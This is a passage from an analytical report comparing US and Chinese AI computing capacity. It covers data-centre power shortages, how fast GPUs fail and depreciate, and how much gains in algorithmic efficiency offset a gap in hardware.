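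Larger systems also lose time to communication. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's 384-chip system can do the same, but Epoch AI says Huawei's next system, the 8,192-chip SuperPoD, can't. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, leaving processors idle while they still draw power. Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how well this works.

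Nvidia's chips are also becoming more efficient. The company claims its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. That figure probably describes favourable workloads, but if real improvements come close, Huawei's chips will need several times as much electricity as Nvidia's to do the same work, even if Huawei's also improve.

### American chips and American power

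American companies need far more data-centre power for their AI chips than Chinese companies do. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. Five American companies owned 71% of the computing power, so their chips probably account for about 21 gigawatts, some of it abroad. Chinese companies owned 5%, which would come to 1.5 gigawatts, or somewhat more because their chips are less efficient.

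DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) expects American data centres to reach 118 gigawatts by 2030 and the country to keep a substantial lead over China. Other forecasts are hard to reconcile with this. The property company JLL expects 200 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, up from 103, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (孙, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that expects China's data centres to use 774 billion kilowatt-hours that year, an average of 88 gigawatts. The American and Chinese figures add up to 206 gigawatts, more than JLL's total for the whole world. At least one of the three forecasts must be wrong, or they count different kinds of data centre.

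Connecting these sites is slow. In the region served by PJM, the grid operator for northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a new power plant now takes more than eight years from application to operation, up from less than two in 2008. *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* reports that PJM's latest auction for future generating capacity fell six gigawatts short of its reliability target, and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of a 47-gigawatt US shortfall by 2028. Buyers also wait 143 weeks for a transformer in the United States, compared with 48 in China, according to *US vs China*.

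Money isn't the main obstacle to powering American data centres. Moody's estimates that they will need 45 gigawatts of new generation through 2030, at a cost of $110 billion (The Straits Times, *America's AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars). That is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of the $57 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's Stargate sites cost. In *The real bottleneck*, fullmetalresearcher likewise expects chip buyers to pay a premium for reliable electricity, and many companies are building gas plants beside their data centres.

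Sources disagree on whether power or chips limit American computing more. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was more a shortage of power than of GPUs, according to ruima (2025). CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power the significant binding constraint on AI progress. But by May 2026, CNAS considered chip production the tighter limit.

Construction figures show how both could be right. Nvidia's 2026 output will need roughly 18 gigawatts, if each chip draws as much as a B300 and other equipment adds as much as Epoch AI assumes. If American buyers take three-quarters of it, they will need more than 13 gigawatts of powered data-centre space for one year's chips. The industry has managed fast growth so far. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. But in November 2026 the International Energy Agency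 found that electricity supply was barely keeping up with AI data centres (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). If so, a modest change in chip deliveries or grid connections would be enough to change whether chips or power is the worse shortage.

### How to tell which shortage binds

What companies do with their spare chips and spare space is more informative than national totals of chips and gigawatts.

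| What to look for | If chips are scarcer | If power is scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| New data halls with electricity | Stand partly empty | Fill as soon as they open |
| Delivered chips | Go straight into use | Sit in storage |
| Older chips | Stay in use and keep their rental price | Make way for chips that do more per watt |
| What buyers pay extra for | Chips and memory | Connected sites and on-site generators |

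In China, most of these signs suggest that chips are the limit. Huawei's 910C had already sold out by August 2026 (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). In September, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). The smaller chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX gave up GPUs it had set aside for its own use to supply ByteDance. The higher prices partly reflect more expensive memory, but customers wouldn't pay them if they had chips to spare.

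The 950DT's new price also weakens the case for Chinese chips on memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT would match a $40,000 B300 on that measure. At the price Reuters reports, it provides only about half as much bandwidth per dollar.

Idle data centres in western China are less reliable evidence. Some may be empty because no chips were available, but others may be too far from customers or hold chips that developers find hard to use. ChinaTalk compared its count of the chips China can use with a separate estimate that Chinese AI work requires about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two figures nearly matched, which suggests that little good computing capacity sits unused, though the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork.

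The evidence on what limits the United States is mixed. Companies are paying for their own gas turbines, which suggests a shortage of electricity. But the rental price of the H100 rose in 2026, which fits a shortage of chips better. If electricity were the only limit, owners would replace H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt, and the old ones would lose value. Both shortages can exist at once because some companies don't have enough chips for the sites they have secured, while others don't have enough sites for the chips they have ordered.

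If companies published how many chips they had received and switched on each quarter, planners could see a backlog of unused chips forming. Without such figures, they can watch the chip factories and the grid. New factories take two to four years to build, so chips could remain scarce until about 2028. Grid connections could become the tighter limit before then, especially if Texas, where projects connect fastest, becomes less welcoming to data centres. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) reports that the Democrat Gina Hinojosa's victory in the November election for governor has made the rules for new data centres there less certain.

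## How fast installed hardware loses its value

The shortages in each country also affect how long owners keep their old chips, and so how much of today's compute will still be working in five years. Planners need a figure for this loss, but published estimates of an AI chip's working life range from about three to nine years.

### Failure, obsolescence and displacement

A country can lose installed compute through failure, obsolescence or displacement. A chip fails when it breaks and nobody can repair it. It becomes obsolete when it still works but earns less than its electricity and upkeep cost, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Displacement happens before obsolescence, when the owner replaces a chip that is still profitable with a newer one that would earn more from the same power.

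Suppose a data hall has 130 kilowatts of power and holds 100 H100s. At $2.35 an hour each, the rate for one-year contracts in March 2026, they bring in $235 an hour. The same power could run a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which would bring in about $407 an hour at the rents of $5.50 to $5.80 per chip that Digital Citizen reports. The rack costs about $3 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a 2026 paper by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga. Used H100s sold for about $18,500 each in March, so selling the old chips would cover more than half the cost of the rack. If the hall is rented out 70% of the time, the extra income would cover the rest in just over a year. The owner has good reason to switch, even though the H100s earn almost six times what they cost to run.

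The country loses no compute if a domestic buyer has power to run the old chips. If the old chips go abroad or are scrapped, the country gains about 162 H100-equivalents from the new rack but loses 100. Replacing old chips should therefore take more compute out of the national stock in the United States, where sites with power are scarce, than in China, where electricity is plentiful.

Obsolescence lowers a chip's price but not its rated performance. An H100 that rents for a third of its 2023 price still does one petaflop at 16-bit precision. An analyst measuring capacity in exaflops should subtract only chips that have failed or been switched off. Discounting older chips for their lower rents as well would count obsolescence twice, because newer chips already enter the total at a higher rating.

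### What the loss rate changes

A single equation links the stock of compute to its losses:

next year's stock = (1 − loss rate) × this year's stock + additions

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and adds 20 a year, while a rival has 10 and adds 40.

| Year | Leader, no loss | Rival, no loss | Leader, 25% lost yearly | Rival, 25% lost yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
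| 1 | 120 | 50 | 95 | 48 |
| 2 | 140 | 90 | 91 | 76 |
| 3 | 160 | 130 | 88 | 97 |
| 4 | 180 | 170 | 86 | 113 |
| 5 | 200 | 210 | 85 | 124 |

The rival passes the leader in year five if neither loses any capacity, and in year three if both lose 25% a year. At that rate, the leader loses 25 units in the first year and the rival only 2.5. Each stock eventually settles at its yearly additions divided by the loss rate, regardless of where it started, which is 80 units for the leader and 160 for the rival.

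Depreciation thus favours the larger producer, currently the American side. If American buyers take three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output, they will add about 17 million H100-equivalents, 10 to 14 times what China is likely to add. The American lead in installed compute was about 9 to 13 to 1 at the end of 2025. Because the two ratios are similar, even a high loss rate would barely change the lead this year. Fast depreciation would help China overtake the United States only if China first added more chips each year than the United States did.

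The loss rate also matters less when additions are growing fast. If they grow by a factor *g* each year and the loss rate is *d*, the stock settles at a fixed multiple of the latest year's additions:

stock = additions ÷ (1 − (1 − d) ÷ g)

| Yearly growth in additions | Stock with no loss, in years of current additions | Stock with 25% yearly loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 1.8 | 1.5 | 16% |
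| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 10% | 11.0 | 3.1 | 71% |

When hardware additions grow 2.3-fold a year, more than half of the stock is under a year old, so there is little old hardware to lose. CNAS estimates that AI compute production has recently grown faster, at more than threefold a year. Growth can't stay that fast for long. If it slows to 10% a year, a planner who ignores depreciation will expect more than three times the stock that actually exists.

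Even if China stopped adding capacity after reaching its 2030 target of 9,800 exaflops, it would have to replace old hardware. If hardware lasts five years, that takes 9,800 ÷ 5 = 1,960 exaflops of replacements a year, close to China's whole official stock in mid-2026. That is 490 exaflops a quarter, more than the 424 China needs to add each quarter to reach the target. If hardware lasted eight years, replacements would fall to about 1,225 exaflops a year.

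Some chips will need replacing before 2030, because every chip installed by the end of 2025 will be at least five years old when the target falls due. If China had to replace all 1,590 exaflops of that capacity, it would need to install about 518 exaflops a quarter from September 2026, 22% more than if it replaced none. It isn't clear from the ministry's announcements whether it removes retired chips from its total.

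### How often chips fail

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of its 2024 language model, Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages, 220 of them caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. Those 220 are equivalent to about nine stoppages a year for every hundred chips, which many commentators quote as a 9% failure rate. But Meta counted interruptions to the job, not dead chips, as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. Most memory errors clear after the chip switches to a spare row of memory and restarts.

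Zeoli finds much lower rates in replacement records from Delta, a research supercomputer in Illinois. Its operators made four replacements among 448 A100s over 895 days and two among 608 H100s over 146 days, which is 0.36% and 0.82% a year. Because the H100 figure rests on only two replacements, the true annual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3%.

GPU reliability varies so much between generations that a planner can't safely apply one generation's failure rate to the next. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study, uses records of 19,319 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The first failure in 3,093 of them, or 16%, was a memory error that the chip could detect but not correct. GPUs at the top of a Titan cabinet also failed sooner than those at the bottom. Oak Ridge later ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years, and according to Zeoli only 0.4% ever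 had that kind of memory error. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that H100s run for less than a third as long as A100s between memory errors.

Nearly all the H100 data also come from the chips' first years. *AIReSim* (2026), which simulates failures in AI clusters, describes the usual failure pattern as a "bath-tub" curve, with many failures at first, few in the middle, and more as parts wear out. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so there are no records yet of H100s that are six to eight years old.

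Failures reduce utilisation more than they reduce the stock of chips. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, according to an estimate cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). One failure can stop a whole training job. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates such clusters assuming that 78% of failures are in hardware and take three to five days to fix. At Meta's failure rate, with four days per repair, only about 24 of the 16,384 chips would be out of action at any time. But if each failed chip idled a tightly linked group of 72, about 1,700 chips, or 11%, would be unavailable.

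Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 855 days of error logs from the Delta supercomputer in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time, yet they projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity. Raising availability to 99.9% would cut the spare capacity needed to about a quarter of that amount.

### What rents and resale prices show

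Economists measure a machine's depreciation by how fast its rental value falls as it ages. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies this measure to AI models, and Zeoli's figures allow the same calculation for chips. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $2.75 in September 2026, a fall of nearly 30% a year. Amazon first rented out the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year.

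The H100's rental price did not fall steadily. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. CNAS found that the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with these prices and the $4.77 spot price Zeoli gives for mid-2024. The sources may cover different kinds of contract, but they agree that rents rose in early 2026.

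Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) proposes two tests of whether old chips still have value. The first is whether a chip's work sells for more than its electricity and cooling cost; if it doesn't, the chip is worth almost nothing. The second is whether rental prices reflect strong demand for old chips. When the article appeared in December 2025, shortly after the low in contract prices, the evidence seemed to favour sceptics who doubted that old chips keep their value. The A100 now passes both tests. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for data centre space, so even at the bottom of its price range it earns two and a half times its running cost.

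Resale prices have fallen much further. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected second-hand prices up to March 2026. The V100 had fallen from $10,000 at its launch in 2018 to $60, and the 40-gigabyte A100 from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. They fitted each chip's price *P* to its age *t* in months:

P(t) = launch price × e^(−(t ÷ τ)^β)

For the A100, τ is 61.7 months and β is 4.66. A β above 1 means the percentage loss gets larger each year. The fitted curve puts the A100's price at about $280 by March 2027, which seems unlikely while its rents are holding up. The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on few prices and none from the chips' first three years.

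The prices are also uncertain. IntuitionLabs, which warns that it had to rely largely on asking prices, cites prices from about $2,000 to $7,800 for the 40-gigabyte A100. At $1,900, the card would cost half of what a rented A100 earns in a year after running costs. Part of the difference is that the buyer still needs a server, a network and a powered building.

Chips with a low resale price can still be useful. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran it for a year, serving language models with up to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). At March 2026 prices, the cluster would cost $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a server with eight B200s. But old chips are less energy-efficient. On an average power grid, they can emit over 40 times as much carbon per token as newer ones when running the 70-billion-parameter model, and the researchers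 found them economical only where electricity is cheap.

### Accounting lives and the dispute over profits

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. A company that buys $1 billion of servers reports an expense of $167 million a year if it assumes six years of use, and $200 million if it assumes five. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compiles these useful-life assumptions from the companies' latest annual reports.

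| Company | Assumed server life | Latest change reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Cut some equipment from six to five in January 2025; 2025 depreciation rose by $1.4 billion |
| Meta | Five to five and a half years | Raised most servers to five and a half in January 2025; 2025 depreciation fell by $2.92 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | Generally six years | None stated |
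| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

None of these companies reports a separate useful life for GPUs. Amazon attributed its cut in useful life to faster technological change, particularly in AI, in the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* of its annual report. Meta lengthened its useful-life estimates on the same day.

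Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accuses the big cloud companies of overstating their profits and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also argues that chips last far less time than company accounts assume, because heat and heavy use wear them out and much faster models soon appear. Delta's replacement records and the A100's rental prices count against both parts of that argument, though neither covers Blackwell.

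Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, isn't persuaded that the six-year lives are unreasonable. Under accounting rules, a machine's life is how long the company itself expects to use it, so Amazon and Meta can both be right to assign different lives to similar servers. A company that overestimates must also record the shortfall later, as Amazon did with about $920 million of charges when it decided to retire some equipment early. Cooper is more concerned that American rules let a company depreciate a data centre's parts together, even if some wear out much sooner than others, which can make depreciation too low in the early years.

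Zeoli thinks six years is about the right period for writing off the cost of a chip, but that companies should charge more of it in the early years. His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and is rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and about $12,000 a year by the end. Spreading the cost equally over six years means charging $6,667 a year, which is 21% of the first year's earnings and 56% of the last year's. While a company is growing fast, its profits look high because most of its chips are new. Zeoli estimates that its margin would fall by about ten percentage points if growth stopped, even if every chip kept working.

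The lifetimes companies assign to chips in their accounts are poor evidence of how long compute lasts, but they can affect how much a country adds. If companies had to shorten them, reported profits would fall and investors might pay for fewer new chips. Carpinelli and colleagues are less worried about this because they estimate that a new data centre pays for itself in about a year. Their estimate uses advertised rents of more than $10 an hour per Blackwell chip and assumes nearly full use. At about $5.65 an hour and 70% use, a rack of these chips would take about two years to pay for itself. Carpinelli and colleagues do expect replacement spending to be a lasting burden once companies have built up their capacity.

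### Whether the shortage of 2026 lengthened useful lives

The shortage made old chips more valuable and probably delayed their retirement. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that half of the suppliers asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and that most expected none to become available as contracts ended. Some customers were subletting part of their clusters. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the chip.

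There is less direct evidence of owners postponing retirement, and it mostly concerns ordinary servers. CNAS reports that Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer because memory was scarce. Servers that don't run AI would stay in use for seven years instead of six. Meta also moved memory from retired servers into new ones, according to TechSpot (2026).

Before the shortage, AI chips commonly stayed in service for many years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, retired its K80, P100 and P40 chips seven to nine years after their launch, and the V100 after about seven and a half. These figures overstate the life of a typical chip, because Azure kept installing each model after its launch, and they don't show how many chips had already been removed. The same caution applies to Google's report, cited by Fortune (2025), that it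 runs seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full utilisation.

Old chips also stay in use longer because owners move them to less demanding work. According to SiliconANGLE, a chip is typically used for training in its first two years, live inference in the next two, and then jobs that can wait. The shortage may have slowed this shift, but it didn't make the hardware more durable. If chip factories catch up with demand while electricity stays scarce, American owners could retire several years' worth of old chips at once.

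### What a country cut off from new chips should assume

A country that can't buy better chips should expect the ones it has to stay useful until they break. A newer chip makes an older one obsolete only if the owner can get the newer one. Analysts quoted by Fortune expected China to keep buying older chips, partly on the black market. Cheap power also helps keep old chips worth running, since their main drawback is the electricity they use.

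Repairs are a bigger problem. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM has reported hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month in its AI systems, many of which the manufacturer had to fix. A country under sanctions may not be able to send chips back. If it had the same failure rate and could never repair a tenth of the failures, it would lose about 2.4 to 6% of its hardware a year, well above the rate at which Delta replaced cards. After five years it would still have 73 to 89% of its original stock. Cao and colleagues kept 10% more GPUs than they needed in case of failures, and a country expecting sanctions would be wise to hold at least as large a share in reserve.

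China is less exposed than most countries because it makes its own chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated performance, according to Epoch AI. But China's older Nvidia chips will be hard to repair, and China may need to use them for longer than American owners would use theirs.

A country that adds no new chips falls behind a rival that keeps building, even if none of its existing chips fail. If the rival doubled its compute every year, the ratio of the country's compute to the rival's would fall to 1/32 of its starting value in five years, or to about 1/44 if the country also lost 6% of its compute each year. Careful maintenance can keep hospitals and research centres running, but it can't preserve that ratio.

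### What data would settle the loss rate

Current evidence suggests that about 1% of chips fail and need replacing each year, at least early in their lives. If owners also retire chips after five to eight years, a stock that has stopped growing would lose roughly 13 to 21% a year. A loss rate of 25% therefore looks pessimistic, but it can't be ruled out for Blackwell chips, which run hotter and have only a short record.

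A better estimate needs records that follow each chip from installation to removal and explain why it was removed. The Titan data come close, because they record when and how each GPU first failed, and include GPUs that never failed. But they stop at the first failure, which might be repairable. A full record would also show whether the owner repaired the chip, moved it to easier work, sold it, or scrapped it to free power for a newer one.

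Companies hold such records but don't publish them. For *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) had to reconstruct Meta's fleet from public statements. He chose Meta because it has said more about its chip numbers than its competitors have. He wants companies to disclose enough for investors to assess separately whether the companies are depreciating chips too slowly, what it costs to maintain their capacity, and whether the investment pays.

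Governments could calculate China's national loss rate if its ministry published only the gross capacity installed each quarter alongside the total. Subtracting the change in the total from the capacity installed would give the amount lost. The loss rate would also matter under a treaty that allowed countries to make only replacement chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. A country that claimed to lose 20% of its stock a year could make four times as many new chips as one with the same stock that claimed 5%, so inspectors would need to see the retired hardware.

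## Whether better software makes up for less hardware

Developers keep finding ways to get better AI from the same amount of computation. If those gains are large enough, a country could keep up with a rival that has far more chips. The United States has roughly ten times China's compute, yet most estimates put Chinese models only months behind American ones. A tenfold hardware lead should produce a lag of about that length when the whole field is advancing quickly, so the short lag is not proof that software can replace hardware.

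### How analysts measure efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Analysts measure it by tracking how much computing it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a test score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which efficiency triples every year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Efficiency gains include improvements in training data as well as algorithms.

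Effective compute combines hardware and software:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer that doubles its chips while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

The common assumption of a threefold gain each year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted an equation relating each model's error in predicting standard collections of text to its size, training data and publication date. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). Growth in compute still contributed more to progress than better methods did.

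Ho has since become less confident in that number. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he explains that the equation assumed every developer had equally good software at any given date. One critic's correction could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The error ranges of the estimates Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold a year for all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

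Much of this spread comes from the method. Some researchers draw a line through the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got results from 2-fold to 400-fold a year this way, with a median of about 10-fold, but called the method quite unreliable because there were so few data points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute behind the draft treaty described earlier, uses a similar method and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold. Because such lines can include models that learned from a stronger model's answers, they may be a better guide to how fast a follower can catch up than to how fast the leader can advance.

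Controlled experiments give much lower figures. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) trained small models on every combination of each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The researchers expect these figures to understate progress at the largest developers, because some designs help only in models far bigger than those tested.

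The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2-fold to 6-fold a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A planner can reasonably start from 3-fold, but shouldn't rely on any conclusion that fails at 2-fold or 10-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

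A single yearly figure also doesn't show who benefits. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the improvements in a small modern language model one at a time. Most saved less than half the compute each, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers then compared models of different sizes and found most of the missing gain. Modern language models use the Transformer, a design that replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a low level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added 3.7-fold, and everything else added 2.6-fold. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold,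 or 2.1-fold a year. A developer limited to 10^16 operations, a tiny run by today's standards, would have gained only about 20-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones. For a tenfold difference in compute, however, the effect is modest. The gain rose from 20-fold at 10^16 operations to 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, or by about 2.3 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Eleven years of shared progress would then have turned a 10 to 1 lead in compute into an effective lead of 23 to 1, widening it by 8% a year. The estimate is also fragile because it extrapolates from small experiments by as much as five powers of ten, as Epoch AI points out.

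The effect could be much stronger if a new method needed a minimum scale to work at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of (quality of algorithms, training compute) × training compute

Suppose the leader has 100 units of training compute and the follower has 10. With algorithms of quality 10, their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. If the quality rises to 100 and both have the same algorithms, the leader's capability rises to 10,000 while the follower's stays at 100. The paper also suggests an explanation that is better news for the follower. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a country short of chips might find methods that suit a smaller scale.

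Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much training compute, shared methods and each company's own methods contributed to scores on a broad knowledge test. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Shared methods improved 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

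Methods mattered far more below the frontier. The compute large developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. Some companies were consistently more efficient than others, and even models from the same company could differ in efficiency by more than 40-fold. The study's compute figures leave out most of the reasoning training that has driven progress since, so its estimate of 80 to 90% may no longer hold.

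### The cost of running a model

For a country that mainly wants to use AI, efficiency in running models matters more than efficiency in training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest market price per token between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for large profit margins because anyone can download and run them. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed a fall of about 3-fold a year to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this part at 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 6.8.

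The cost of running the best available model, by contrast, rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and produce more text while they reason. On a test of PhD-level science questions, about half the measured progress accompanied higher spending per test. A hospital satisfied with last year's model can therefore expect its computing needs to fall quickly, but an army or research laboratory that always wants the newest model can't.

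### What efficiency does to a ratio and a target

When two countries use the same methods, efficiency cancels out of the ratio between them:

effective ratio = (leader's compute × its efficiency) ÷ (rival's compute × its efficiency)

The country with a tenth of the hardware would need methods ten times as efficient as its rival's to catch up through software alone. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the country would need to be ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years ahead, using methods its rival doesn't have. That lead is about two years if efficiency triples annually.

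| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Private lead that offsets a tenfold hardware gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

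Even a one-year private lead looks hard to keep. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several competitors produced similar models within months.

A target in exaflops doesn't account for any of this. China's target for 2030 is 6.2 times its official stock at the end of 2025. If China met that target and efficiency tripled every year, its effective compute would rise about 1,500-fold. China could still fall further behind, because if American compute grew tenfold over the same five years, an American lead of 10 to 1 would widen to 16 to 1.

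China could also miss the target and still have all the computing it needs. Suppose planners chose 9,800 exaflops to run a fixed set of services, expecting efficiency to double every year, but it tripled instead. By 2030 each exaflop would do 1.5^5, or 7.6, times as much work as they expected, so 1,290 exaflops would be enough, which is less than China had at the end of 2025. The British forecast in gigawatts could be wrong in the same way.

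### Why cheaper AI can raise the demand for chips

People usually use more of a service when its price falls. If software becomes three times as efficient, running twice as many tasks takes a third less compute, but running five times as many takes two-thirds more. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares AI to Watt's steam engine and argues that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market by more than tenfold, so total energy use rises.

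Spending by the largest American developers fits this argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures don't show how much of the growth comes from cheaper AI and how much from better AI, which would attract customers even at a constant price. But the conclusion for a planner is much the same, because efficiency gains have so far come with more demand for chips.

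### The case that scarcity makes a country efficient

The best evidence that good methods can make up for missing chips comes from Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as high. Epoch also suggests that scarcity might help, because a developer with few chips has a strong reason to try risky methods that save compute, while one with very large training runs has more to lose if an experiment fails.

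The gap in test scores narrowed further in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

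Kimi K3, however, is a poor example of better software making up for less hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any recent flagship model from its Chinese competitors. At 8-bit precision, its parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

DeepSeek's efficiency is less exceptional than its reputation, too. Mertens and colleagues found that it got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which specialised in small models, got about 60 times as much. (Efficiency is easier to achieve in small models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek.)

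Chinese developers also had more hardware than accounts of a chip shortage suggest. In the RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the researcher Lennart Heim writes that Nvidia's H800, a chip modified to comply with the first American export rules, enabled DeepSeek's rise. He adds that TSMC, deceived by a Chinese intermediary, made about three million dies for Huawei, enough for chips with the combined computing power of roughly a million H100s.

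### The case that efficiency favours the side with more chips

Heim had already argued in 2023 that efficiency wouldn't remove a hardware lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets better performance for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so almost anyone could do it by then, but a company that still spent $1,000 could train a much better one.

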